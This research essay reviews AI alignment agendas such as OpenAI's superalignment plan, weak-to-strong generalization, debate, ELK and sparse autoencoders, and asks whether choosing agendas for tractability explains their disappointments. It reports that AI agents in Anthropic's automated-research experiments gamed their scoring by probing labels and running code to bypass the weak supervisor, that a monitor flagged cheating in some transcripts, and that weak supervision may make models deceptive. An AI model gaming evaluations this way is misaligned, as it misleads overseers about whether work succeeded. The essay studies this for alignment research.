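- a test of the whole process, in which researchers deliberately train misaligned models and see whether their methods catch them.

OpenAI gave three reasons for optimism: many ideas had shown promise in preliminary experiments, researchers had increasingly useful measures of progress, and they could study many of the problems on existing models. All three are about tractability. OpenAI also called superintelligence alignment "a tractable machine learning problem", but it did so while recruiting machine learning experts, so the wording may be partly promotional. On the same page, it called the goal incredibly ambitious and said that success wasn't guaranteed. It explained in a footnote that it had chosen superintelligence, a harder target than human-level AI,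 because it was unsure how fast the technology would develop.

OpenAI's definition of success required it to convince the machine learning and safety communities, with evidence and arguments, that it had solved the problem. If it couldn't reach very high confidence, it hoped its findings would at least help everyone plan.

### Leike's deadline and his confidence

Leike told 80,000 Hours that four years was "a middle ground", because nobody knew how much time there would be and the team wanted an ambitious deadline that it could still meet. He gave intermediate dates the same month in AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. By mid-2025, the team should know which techniques would align the automated researcher, leaving mostly engineering. By mid-2026, it should have mostly finished building that researcher, as long as AI was capable enough by then, and it would spend the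 last year using it. Leike said OpenAI would have to tell the public if the team had not succeeded by the deadline.

He put the chance that some version of the plan would align superintelligence at 85%, up from about 60% a year earlier. The 85% figure wasn't a forecast for July 2027, so it is consistent with the 15% chance of success within the four years on a play-money prediction market.

He was confident partly because RLHF had worked much better than he expected and language models already understood a great deal about what people want. But he also said that he originally had no idea how to align a superintelligence, and that aligning something only as smart as its makers was "a lot easier". His remarks are direct evidence from the time that a founder compared two routes and preferred one because it was easier.

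In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leike argued that perhaps nobody alive could align a superintelligence, but that people only had to align the next generation of models. An aligned AI as capable as they were could then align the generation after that, and so on up to superintelligence. The argument's weakness is that every step has to work. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success, the chain has only about a 60% chance, and an unnoticed failure at one step could corrupt all the later ones. Leike accepted that researchers would need to be confident at each step before going on.

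Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked what would be left for the automated researcher to solve. An AI that could do alignment research would have to be creative, plan ahead and understand misalignment very well, so aligning it might already be most of the problem. Leike replied that it wouldn't need long-term goals of its own, because people could give it small, self-contained tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after reading a paper, and then combine the results.

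But Leike also wanted AI to do 99% or even 99.9% of the work. If people still do 1%, research can go at most 100 times faster. Filan objected that deciding what to do next requires the big picture. Leike thought that people could describe the broader goals to the AI and judge each of its suggestions, since evaluating research is easier than doing it. Evaluation may be easier in general, but the plan needed people to recognise good alignment research, and Leike had just pointed out that experts in the field disagree about which directions are promising.

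### Weak models supervising strong ones

The team's best-known result came out in December 2023 in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). Nobody could yet test how people would supervise an AI smarter than themselves, so the researchers used a small model in place of the people and a large model in place of the smarter AI. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained the large model on those labels, which contained some mistakes. They also trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers to see how well it could do with perfect supervision.

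Their measure was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

For example, if the small teacher gets 60% of answers right, the large student gets 75%, and the large model trained on correct answers gets 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that only copied its teacher would recover none of it.

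The student might do better than its supervisor because it can already do the task and needs the labels only to identify which task people want. The danger, as in ELK, is that the student learns to predict its supervisor's labels, including the mistaken ones.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | With the best method for that task |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | About half, for GPT-4 with a teacher at the level of GPT-2 | Nearly 80% |
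| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, over 40% for some closely matched pairs | Clearly better, especially for large students |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | Roughly 10%, almost never over 20% | Still far from the full gap |

The big improvement on language questions came from rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they differed from the teacher's. On many of these question sets, the student then closed almost the whole gap.

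The chatbot task gave the worst results. It is also the closest of the three to real alignment work, because developers use such predictions as the reward in RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models.

The chess experiment was also a small test of Leike's chain. The researchers had the smallest model teach a slightly larger one, which taught a larger one, and so on, instead of having the smallest teach the largest directly. This worked in chess, where plain training coped with small gaps between teacher and student but not with large ones. In preliminary tests, it helped only a little on language questions and not at all with chatbot answers.

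Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why the real problem may be harder than their experiment. Future models will probably predict human behavior very well, so imitating human mistakes may be easier for them than imitating a small model's mistakes was for the student models in the experiment. The student models' training data also included plenty of text by people who could do the tasks, whereas nobody has written examples of superhuman work. Still, the researchers considered their results highly encouraging. They described their methods as proofs of concept that the problem was tractable, not as methods developers should use yet.

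### What later work found

Theorists have since explained when a student can beat its teacher. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes several results that resemble Pythagoras's theorem. In the simplest version, let $d$ be the average squared difference between two sets of predictions. Then

$$d(\text{student}, \text{truth}) \leq d(\text{teacher}, \text{truth}) - d(\text{student}, \text{teacher})$$

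If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the trained student still differs from the teacher by 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15. The student improves because it can't fit all of the teacher's mistakes, so a student flexible enough to copy the teacher perfectly would gain nothing. The result also assumes that the student could learn to produce the correct answers, and that any mixture of predictions it could make is also a prediction it could make. The first assumption reflects the hope behind the approach, that the strong model already represents the answer in some form.

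*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) points to evidence that training a strong model on labels from a weaker one can make the strong model deceptive and worse at reasoning. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) got better results by having the strong model ignore weak labels it didn't need. The weak and strong models in those experiments differed only in size, but future models may also differ from their supervisors in how they reason and plan.

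*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) measures how often the strong model is confidently wrong on questions where the weak model is unsure. These errors are the most worrying because the weak model can't correct them. They were most common when the strong model's predictions had high variance, so high variance may serve as a warning sign. An average such as PGR can't show this problem, because a strong model could recover 80% of the gap and still make its remaining mistakes where the weak model is least able to notice them.

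### How the plan ended

Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024, ten months into the four-year plan. The company then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported for Fortune that the team never received anything close to the promised compute. Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it got much less through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for more. One of them said this held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

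Five of the sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with OpenAI's board to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever then stopped directing the team, which lost the only leader with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the problem had existed from the beginning.

The sources were anonymous, but they agreed on the main point, and Leike's public statement supports them. Exactly which promise OpenAI broke is less clear, because nobody had told the team whether 20% meant an equal share each year or a small amount at first and most of it in the fourth year. Leike had also told 80,000 Hours that the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team", so OpenAI could in theory have kept its promise later or through other teams. That is harder to believe because OpenAI disbanded the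 team it had called its main research bet.

OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike publicly and said that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They described an approach that emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical ways to make future models safe.

### What can an abandoned plan show about difficulty?

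The superalignment plan is what statisticians call a censored observation, one that stops before the event they are waiting for. If a patient leaves a five-year trial after one year, the researchers know the patient survived for at least a year, but not for how long. Similarly, the plan shows only that the problem takes more than ten months with the resources the team had, which hardly anyone doubted.

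Cotton-Barratt's model of problems of unknown difficulty gives a sense of how little this is. Suppose that solving the problem takes between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years, with every order of magnitude equally likely. The chance of success within 1,000 researcher-years is then 67%. Twenty-five people working for ten months supply about 20 researcher-years, and if they haven't succeeded by then, the chance falls to 63%. If they had worked for the full four years and failed, it would have fallen to 50%. (The range is invented, and counting human researchers is crude for a plan that relied on automated ones.)

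Counting the abandoned plan as a failed attempt would make the problem look harder than the evidence warrants. But abandoned plans still belong in the record. Easy problems tend to get solved before anyone cancels the work, so a list of only completed projects makes research look easier than it is.

A censored observation is this uninformative only if the reason for stopping was unrelated to the difficulty of the problem. If doctors withdraw the sickest patients from a trial, the withdrawals are a bad sign. OpenAI's managers might likewise have refused compute because they saw the early results and expected little more. Altman and Brockman's preference for testing current models slightly supports that explanation. However, none of the published reasons was that the research had failed. Kahn's sources blamed internal politics and competing priorities, and the team's last big paper was optimistic.

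The missing compute makes the evidence even weaker. Leike told AXRP that one of the team's main bets was to turn compute into alignment. If Kahn's sources are right, nobody tried the plan that OpenAI announced, and the project that ended was a smaller one with the same name. Its end is better evidence about whether a company will keep funding such a plan than about whether the plan would work.

### OpenAI's later dates

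OpenAI continued to set dates, but for a different goal, automating AI research. In autumn 2025 it said it would have a model able to work as an automated research intern by September 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the company announced that it had met this goal by its own metrics. It also said that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* adds that the intern can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

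The figure of 3.1 measures how much work the agents do, not how valuable or trustworthy that work is. Leike had divided a researcher's tasks into ordinary machine learning work, such as running experiments, and the vaguer work of deciding what alignment research should try. He expected other people to automate the first kind, and saw the superalignment team's job as automating the second and making the result trustworthy. OpenAI's intern goal falls mostly under the first kind. Engadget notes that a day before announcing the goal, the company had acknowledged another case of its AI being misaligned.

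The dates also show how ambitious the 2023 plan was. OpenAI now expects to have its automated AI researcher eight months after the plan's deadline for solving the whole alignment problem.

### Automated alignment research in 2026

Leike later joined Anthropic, where in April 2026 he and his colleagues tested the central idea of the superalignment plan on the superalignment team's own problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents look for better ways for a weak model to supervise a strong one. Both models were small, with 0.5 billion parameters in the weak one and 4 billion in the strong one, and the models' task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer.

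Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. The agents reached 97% after five more days. Anthropic put the cost at about $18,000, or $22 for each hour an agent worked. One of the agents' best methods built on the search for consistent answers that Burns had tried in 2022 as a way to elicit latent knowledge.

The 97% is somewhat inflated because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so the highest score was partly luck, as the optimizer's curse predicts. When the researchers applied two of the agents' methods to new mathematics and coding problems, the best one worked on both and the other failed on coding. They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, but the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues had tried only one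 simple way of drawing out the larger model's knowledge, and suspected that it hadn't worked well enough.

The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Some changed a single answer and worked out the correct label from whether the score rose. On the coding problems, they ran the programs to see which ones worked, so they didn't need the weak supervisor. The researchers caught this because they knew what a legitimate solution looked like, but cheating will be harder to catch in research they can't understand.

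Agents without assigned starting points soon converged on a few similar ideas and did worse than agents that the researchers had started in different directions. Human researchers may converge for career reasons, but that can't explain why these agents did.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported a broader test, in which Claude looked for ways to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of other models. It closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the kind. For deception, the average was 85%, compared with 20% for methods proposed by six experienced safety researchers. The comparison was unfair to the researchers, who had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results. Most of Claude's methods refined published ones. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts.

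One part of this study comes close to Leike's argument about the next generation. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap with only about 2,000 training examples, while the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released closed 72%.

A weaker model can now do much of the work of aligning a stronger one, at least as far as tests can measure. This supports the 2023 plan, and it came within months of Leike's date for a nearly finished automated researcher. But people had already written tests for all ten kinds of misbehaviour, so the agents always had a score to improve. Some failures are too rare or too new to have a test, and Anthropic didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Wen and colleagues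 think the bottleneck is shifting from having ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't game. The superalignment plan also depended on such evaluations.

### Goals with dates at Anthropic

In April 2025, Amodei set a target that by 2027 Anthropic's interpretability tools would reliably detect most problems in a model. The company's interpretability team said in December 2026 that its newest tools weren't yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Anthropic is about to miss the target if "by 2027" means before the year begins, but it still has time if the phrase means during the year. The target didn't require a particular method, so the team could still reach it after giving up on complete reverse-engineering.

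Anthropic has also published more modest goals, each with a date and often a statement of confidence. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) lists the current goals, and its *Previous goals* (2026) records what happened to the rest.

| Goal | Target date | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find ways around its own safeguards at least as well as outside bounty hunters do | January 1, 2027 | Moderate | Completed October 6, 2026 |
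| Write an internal report on data retention | April 1, 2026 | High | Completed March 29, 2026 |
| Choose and begin ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | High | Done by April 2, 2026 |
| Finish the first phase of a highly secure research environment | May 15, 2026, later moved to September 30 | None given | "Broadly achieved" |
| Publish policy proposals | July 1, 2026 | None given | Considered complete on July 8, 2026 |
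| Check training and models against Claude's constitution, its statement of how the model should behave | October 1, 2026 | Moderate for some parts, high for others | Retired October 19, 2026 |

Anthropic did well on these dated goals, but it chose them itself and also judged whether it had met them. Most were also much easier than anything in the superalignment plan, since few people would consider choosing a project or writing a report an open research problem.

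The goal on getting around safeguards was closer to one. Anthropic had a technical approach in mind but warned that progress could be hard to predict. It finished almost three months early, which shows that dated research goals do not always slip. An automated system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. Anthropic had also written down a precise test for the goal before starting.

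The delay to the secure environment is also weak evidence of difficulty, because Anthropic postponed the first phase to use the same people and resources on other security work. But in the same update, Anthropic said early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, which is some evidence against the method.

The alignment goal had the least clear outcome. Anthropic kept the constitution up to date and used interpretability in its assessments, but it tested its own safety arguments less thoroughly than it had intended. It also checked a sample of its training data for conflicts with the constitution, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and no longer does this routinely. It then retired the goal to reconsider which alignment goals would be most effective. Alignment is now the only one of the four areas in its roadmap without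 a dated goal, although Anthropic thinks its AI could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027.

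## Did the way agendas were chosen cause the disappointments?

If choosing by tractability caused the disappointments, the agendas that researchers most clearly chose because they seemed easier should have had the worst technical problems. Superalignment doesn't fit that pattern, because although a founder said at the time that the chosen route was easier, OpenAI broke up the team before anyone could find out how hard it was.

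| | Debate | Eliciting latent knowledge | Sparse autoencoders | Superalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main reason for adoption | Looked more powerful than amplification, and self-play already worked elsewhere | Seemed to contain much of the difficulty of alignment | Might make any internal activity readable | A human-level AI researcher is easier to align than a superintelligence |
| Early estimate | No number | 50% that a worst-case solution exists, 25% for major progress within a year | No number | 85% that some version would eventually work |
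| Main obstacle | Obfuscated arguments | Training couldn't tell an honest reporter from one that imitates human beliefs | Simpler baselines usually did as well or better | The team lost its leaders and never got its compute |
| Kind of revision | Evidence against the method, then partial recovery for a narrower goal | New method, with the original problem postponed | Evidence against the method, a narrower goal and a shift of effort | OpenAI ended its support |
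| State in late 2026 | Works in theory for stable arguments, and has helped to train a model on mathematics | ARC beats sampling on random networks and gives itself about a 10% chance of its most ambitious goals | A tool for exploring unexplained behaviour | No team, but Anthropic and OpenAI are automating parts of the research |

### How much did ease matter in each case?

The evidence is strongest for superalignment, because Leike compared two routes before the outcome was known and called one of them a lot easier. Even there, ease determined only the choice of route, since OpenAI had deliberately aimed at superintelligence rather than the easier target of human-level AI.

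The evidence that debate was chosen for its tractability is weak. Irving and colleagues counted self-play as a reason for hope, but they preferred debate to amplification because of debate's power. The evidence suggests that tractability wasn't the main reason for choosing ELK either. Christiano and colleagues wanted a problem they could make progress on, but they picked ELK because they thought so much else depended on it.

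DeepMind's team says it worked on sparse autoencoders because it wanted a readable account of any activity inside a model, which is a reason based on importance rather than tractability. People who joined later may have had other reasons. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, an index of the field from late 2023, described interpretability as an excellent way in for newcomers, with plenty of ready-made projects, and said it probably had its share of people already. It also quoted a blogger, Niplav, who called interpretability "reasonably tractable" and likely to help in many scenarios, and who thought every other approach should therefore have to show it was better. The index appeared a few weeks after the first popular papers on sparse autoencoders, and it is good evidence from the time that ease drew people into interpretability in general, though not of why the founders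 started working on sparse autoencoders.

Tractability mattered most in the choice of superalignment, which ended for organisational reasons, and least in the choice of ELK, which met some of the most persistent technical obstacles. We would expect the opposite if choosing agendas for their tractability were the main cause of the disappointments, though four cases are far too few to establish a trend.

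### A hard agenda that failed anyway

One of MIRI's agendas is a better test, because nobody could have picked it for being easy. In 2017 MIRI began looking for new foundations for AI that wouldn't rely on gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks by adjusting their weights in small steps. It wanted systems whose reasoning would be transparent from the start. Almost all progress in AI at the time came from gradient descent, so MIRI was proposing to replace the field's most successful technique.

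In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, its executive director Nate Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He meant that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. He couldn't say whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, and others kept trying to rescue the work.

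MIRI gave up the project partly because it was moving too slowly. Soares thought alignment researchers were working to a deadline, so it was worth stopping even if the project might have succeeded eventually. But MIRI had no better project to move to. Its leaders remained just as pessimistic about nearly every other proposal in the field, and expected that their next attempt wouldn't resemble the popular approaches.

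Lack of money can't explain the decision. MIRI had already received about $6.4 million that year, most of it from Open Philanthropy. It skipped its usual winter fundraiser because it didn't yet have a solid plan to show donors.

MIRI's failure counts against streetlighting as a general explanation, because it is the clearest sign that agendas can lose their promise even when nobody chose them for being easy. But MIRI kept most of the research private, so outsiders can't judge whether the problem or the execution caused the failure. The optimizer's curse could also have contributed, since it applies to any choice based on uncertain estimates, including an estimate of which hard problem matters most.

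People may also have drawn the wrong lesson from MIRI's failure. One participant in the discussion of Wentworth's post said it had persuaded many researchers to give up on similar theoretical work. But MIRI later described the directions it pursued from 2017 to 2020 as "engineering-heavy", and a change from the theoretical work on agents it had concentrated on since 2013. The failure of those directions is therefore only indirect evidence about the theoretical work. In its 2020 update, MIRI was still pleased with some of its theoretical research, including a new way of describing agents and a framework for reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses the reasoner can consider.

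### An easy method that spread

Leike said that reinforcement learning from human feedback, by contrast, had worked much better than he expected. Researchers took it up as a tractable first step towards scalable oversight, and it became the standard way to turn a language model into an assistant. The 2023 index gives a guess of about 1,000 full-time staff working on human feedback and related ways of adjusting a model's outputs, compared with about 80 on reverse-engineering models and 30 on superalignment.

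Yet the same index remarked that this was "not really an agenda". The question is whether all that work counts as progress on alignment.

One argument that it does is that models trained this way mostly do what people ask, which was far from guaranteed. Marks made a similar point against Ngo. One objection is that companies needed obedient assistants anyway, so they would have built them without help from alignment researchers. Another is that the method depends on people being able to judge the answers. The weak-to-strong experiments support the second objection, since their results were worst on the task closest to human feedback.

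The two sides also assume different things about AI. The index listed the beliefs someone would need to hold for human feedback to be enough, including that making AI capable is harder than aligning it, that models don't develop hidden goals of their own, and that they can't successfully deceive people on the first attempt. If all of these beliefs are true, human feedback may have solved much of the problem, but if models do develop hidden goals, it may only teach them to look good. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) listed which of the classic alignment problems each agenda could help with. Its entry for this one said that the agenda "implicitly questions this framing".

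Whether human feedback disappointed anyone therefore depends on the goal. It came to look more promising to people who wanted AI that reliably carries out the tasks they give it, but people who wanted a first step towards supervising superhuman AI never saw most of the later steps. Researchers chose it largely because it was tractable, and it did what they built it to do.

### Five explanations and what they predict

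General optimism about research, pressure from employers and funders, and the ordinary failure rate of hard research could also explain the disappointments, as alternatives to the optimizer's curse and streetlighting. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Best match | Worst match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer's curse | Chosen agendas fall short, while rejected ones do slightly better than expected | Individual neurons now look more readable than they did in 2023 | Superalignment, which nobody tried in the form OpenAI announced |
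| General optimism | All agendas fall short, whether chosen or rejected | Barnes and Christiano called their own earlier hopes for debate overly optimistic | Human feedback did better than expected |
| Streetlighting | Researchers meet their milestones, get no closer to the bottleneck, and stay | The long effort to lower the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders | Debate theorists spent years on the case that had defeated them |
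| Pressure from employers and funders | Agendas change when money or leadership changes | Superalignment | MIRI gave up while it was well funded |
| Ordinary failure rate | Most hard agendas fail, however people chose them | MIRI's 2017 research | Human feedback, unless it counts as an easy problem |

There is more evidence for the optimizer's curse than we might expect, given that researchers rarely carry out the agendas they reject. The curse predicts that rejected options will tend to do better than expected, and in interpretability, researchers later went back to some of them. Linear probes, which were older and simpler than sparse autoencoders, beat them at most detection tasks. Individual neurons, which had seemed hopeless in 2023, turned out to be much easier to interpret, at least by Cammarata's preliminary figures. Human feedback, which was only meant to be a stepping stone, also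 did better than expected.

But we know about these cases because they did well. If someone went back to neurons and found them as unreadable as before, the result would attract little attention. The recoveries are also suspiciously large, because selection alone should make rejected options only slightly better than expected. A few striking recoveries are compatible with a small selection effect, but they aren't good evidence for it.

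The curse explains ELK less well, because Christiano forecast that major progress within a year was unlikely. We can't judge from a single forecast like this whether he was too hopeful.

General optimism among researchers doesn't explain the disappointments well. Many were pessimistic about the field as a whole. In AE Studio's early 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers, most didn't think current research was on track to solve alignment (*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*). Leike also became more hopeful over time, and Anthropic finished its project on getting around its own safeguards almost three months early.

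A narrower kind of optimism is more plausible, in which people are sceptical of the field but hopeful about their own area. MIRI's leaders doubted almost everyone else's proposals and still spent three years on a project of their own that failed. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, found something similar when they asked 53 experts to rate areas of AI safety and security that they knew well. All but one named at least one area that scored 4 or more out of 5 for both importance and tractability. The researchers had recruited many of these experts for their important papers in those areas. But people might also choose an area because they have good reasons to think it promising.

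Streetlighting explains parts of these cases better than it explains whole agendas. DeepMind's team spent about a year and a half improving a metric that it later decided meant little, and many debate experiments used questions too shallow for obfuscated arguments to appear. But in both cases researchers noticed the problem and changed what they were doing. Human feedback fits the pattern best, provided the critics are right that it does nothing for the bottleneck, because it met its milestones and researchers kept working on it.

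AE Studio, a consultancy that does its own alignment research, suspects that something like streetlighting affects the whole field. In its survey, researchers were most enthusiastic about interpretability and about evaluations, which test what models can and will do. They were less enthusiastic about getting AI to solve the problem, as in superalignment, and least enthusiastic about theory. AE Studio attributes this to interpretability and evaluations offering quick progress that is tangible, measurable and prestigious. However, the survey didn't ask researchers why they found an approach promising. AE Studio also has an interest in this explanation, because it works on neglected approaches and says its own work would fall into the unpopular category.

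Pressure from employers best explains the end of superalignment at OpenAI. Arb Research found no named successor to the team by the end of 2025, and no public alignment agenda at the company. Pressure also explains part of Anthropic's change of priorities in interpretability, since many of the company's urgent needs arise from models it is selling. But it doesn't explain why MIRI and ARC, both nonprofits with patient funders, also changed course.

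The simplest explanation is that hard research often fails. If 80% of ambitious research programmes disappoint their founders, all four in a group of four would disappoint about 41% of the time, and we wouldn't need another explanation. If only half disappoint, the chance is about 6%, and a special cause becomes more plausible. Nobody knows the true rate for alignment, but the 2023 index suggests it is high. Its editor wrote that in five years "the live agendas have changed completely", unless they were defined very broadly.

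This explanation is compatible with nearly any set of results. To test it, we would compare how often agendas failed when researchers chose them for ease with how often other agendas failed. The few examples available suggest that ease helped, since human feedback succeeded on its own terms and MIRI's project didn't. But easy work should be easier to complete, and these examples don't show whether completing it was worth as much as completing harder work would have been.

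### Why famous disappointments mislead

All four agendas are famous, and an agenda usually becomes famous because people expect a lot from it. Looking back at famous agendas therefore selects for high early estimates of their promise, so we should expect disappointment even if the founders had chosen their projects at random.

A fair comparison would include agendas that never attracted much hope, but few people write about those. The 2023 index includes a "graveyard" of inactive agendas to help address the field's lack of common knowledge about what researchers had abandoned and why. Several entries were ambitious and difficult theoretical ideas, such as logical inductors (a mathematical account of how to assign probabilities to statements that haven't been proved yet) and learning the whole of human values. This modestly supports the view that hard agendas fail too.

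The graveyard isn't a reliable record of failure, though. In 2023 it included debate, with a note that the work now went under other names. By 2025 debate had its own entry again among the live agendas, and in 2026 researchers published some of its best results. Another entry in the graveyard had merely turned into work on critiques by AI.

Lists of active agendas have the opposite bias. Arb says it tries to include early and obscure work but mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning things people can already write papers about. A survey of such a list would make the field seem to prefer easy problems even if many people were quietly working on hard ones. MIRI's project, for instance, was private by default.

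The lack of numerical estimates is the hardest gap to fill. Of the four agendas, only ELK and superalignment had any from a founder, and Leike's 85% had no date attached. For debate and sparse autoencoders, we have to infer how hopeful people were from their wording. "Promising" might mean a 10% chance of transforming the field or a 70% chance of helping a little, and a researcher who later feels disappointed can easily remember having meant the higher figure.

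### What the dated ratings show

*Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews from 2024, found that researchers were most excited about interpretability (reverse-engineering models), evaluations (testing models without looking inside them), and governance. AE Studio's survey from the same year broadly agrees. Interpretability was near the top of both lists a year before DeepMind's team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Its fall from favour fits the optimizer's curse, but evaluations were also a favourite and have kept their standing.

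Only O'Brien and colleagues offer separate ratings of importance and tractability. For each of 105 areas, they asked whether solving it would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, and whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. By these measures, eight areas were rated highly important but not tractable. They included ELK and mechanistic reasoning, which both involve understanding models deeply. The others were security engineering tasks, such as controlling access to models.

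This contrasts sharply with 2021, when Christiano and colleagues wrote that ELK felt tractable. Views probably did change, because by 2025 people had seen several years of slow progress. But the founders and the experts were different people answering different questions, and ARC had never said that $10 million and two years would be enough.

The survey also shows how a ranking method can favour easy problems. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's average importance by its average tractability. An area that scored 5 for importance and 2 for tractability would get 10 points and rank below one that scored 3.5 for both, which would get 12.25. A funder with $10 million to spend in two years might reasonably want that order, but one with more money or patience might not, which is why the researchers listed the eight hard areas separately. Each area received only about five ratings, so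 the scores are very uncertain. The top-scoring area, on how abilities emerge as models grow, had three ratings for importance and four for tractability.

Nobody repeated either survey with the same questions, so the surveys can't measure change. The yearly reviews come closer to doing so because they estimate how many full-time staff work on each agenda.

| Line of work | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
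| Human feedback and similar training | About 1,000 | More than 1,000 | More than 500 |
| Superalignment and automated alignment research | About 30 | 10–50 | No named successor at OpenAI |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | No separate entry | 10–50 | 2–20 |
| ARC's theoretical work | No estimate | 1–10 | 1–10 |

The largest apparent fall in staff is in weak-to-strong generalisation, where the 2025 estimate is less than half the previous year's. A fall would fit with the end of the superalignment team, which had started this work, but both figures are guesses with overlapping ranges, so the true number might have been 15 in both years. The apparent fall in human feedback is even less reliable, because it depends on how reviewers separate alignment work from ordinary product development.

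ARC's staff numbers barely changed while its approach changed almost completely, which is a good reason not to treat staff numbers as a measure of promise. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, a 2022 overview, reported that ARC had three researchers, who divided their time between ELK and testing whether language models would seek power.

The categories changed too. According to the methods section of the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, its list of agendas is specific to 2025, after the reviewers split some agendas and merged others. The 2024 reviewers spent about an hour on each entry. The reviews also sometimes recorded what organisations had announced rather than what they later did. The 2023 index credited superalignment with roughly $100 million of compute, based on OpenAI's pledge, although Fortune's sources said the team got far less.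 These numbers alone don't clearly show that any agenda became more or less promising.

### Can alignment look easier while its agendas look worse?

By the time OpenAI announced its plan, Leike was much more confident that it would work than he had been a year earlier. Other researchers have also come to think that alignment as a whole is easier than they once feared, mainly because language models learn a great deal about what people want from human writing and often write out their reasoning in words that people can check. Earlier worries had centred on systems that would pursue a goal without understanding what people meant by it.

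There is no contradiction in thinking this and also being disappointed by particular agendas, because several routes may lead to the same goal. Suppose there are four independent agendas, each with a 30% chance of solving the problem, and one success is enough. The chance that at least one succeeds is 76%. If all four estimates then fall to 15%, the chance drops to 48%. But if a new route appears with a 60% chance of success, the total rises to 79%, slightly higher than at the start, even though every original agenda has lost half its promise. (Real agendas share many assumptions, so their chances aren't independent, and alignment may need several of them to work together.)

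A discovery can make an agenda less promising while improving the outlook overall. Sparse autoencoders disappointed partly because linear probes worked so well. That was bad news for people who had spent years on sparse autoencoders, but anyone who only wanted to detect harmful requests already had a tool that worked and took little compute. The more people can learn from a model's written reasoning, the less they need a method for reading its internal activity, though written reasoning may not stay this informative.

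Christiano held both attitudes in 2026. He thought ARC would probably miss its most ambitious goals, but also that existing methods would probably last until AI becomes broadly superhuman.

The upward revisions are evidence against the idea that everyone in alignment was too optimistic, but they rest mostly on models whose work people can still judge, at least with help. Debate, ELK and superalignment were meant for AI whose work people can't judge, and good behaviour in today's assistants is weaker evidence about such AI. Even a researcher who has become more hopeful may expect the work to take too long. Most researchers in AE Studio's survey expected human-level AI to be more than five years away, and they still didn't think the field was on track to solve alignment before it arrived.
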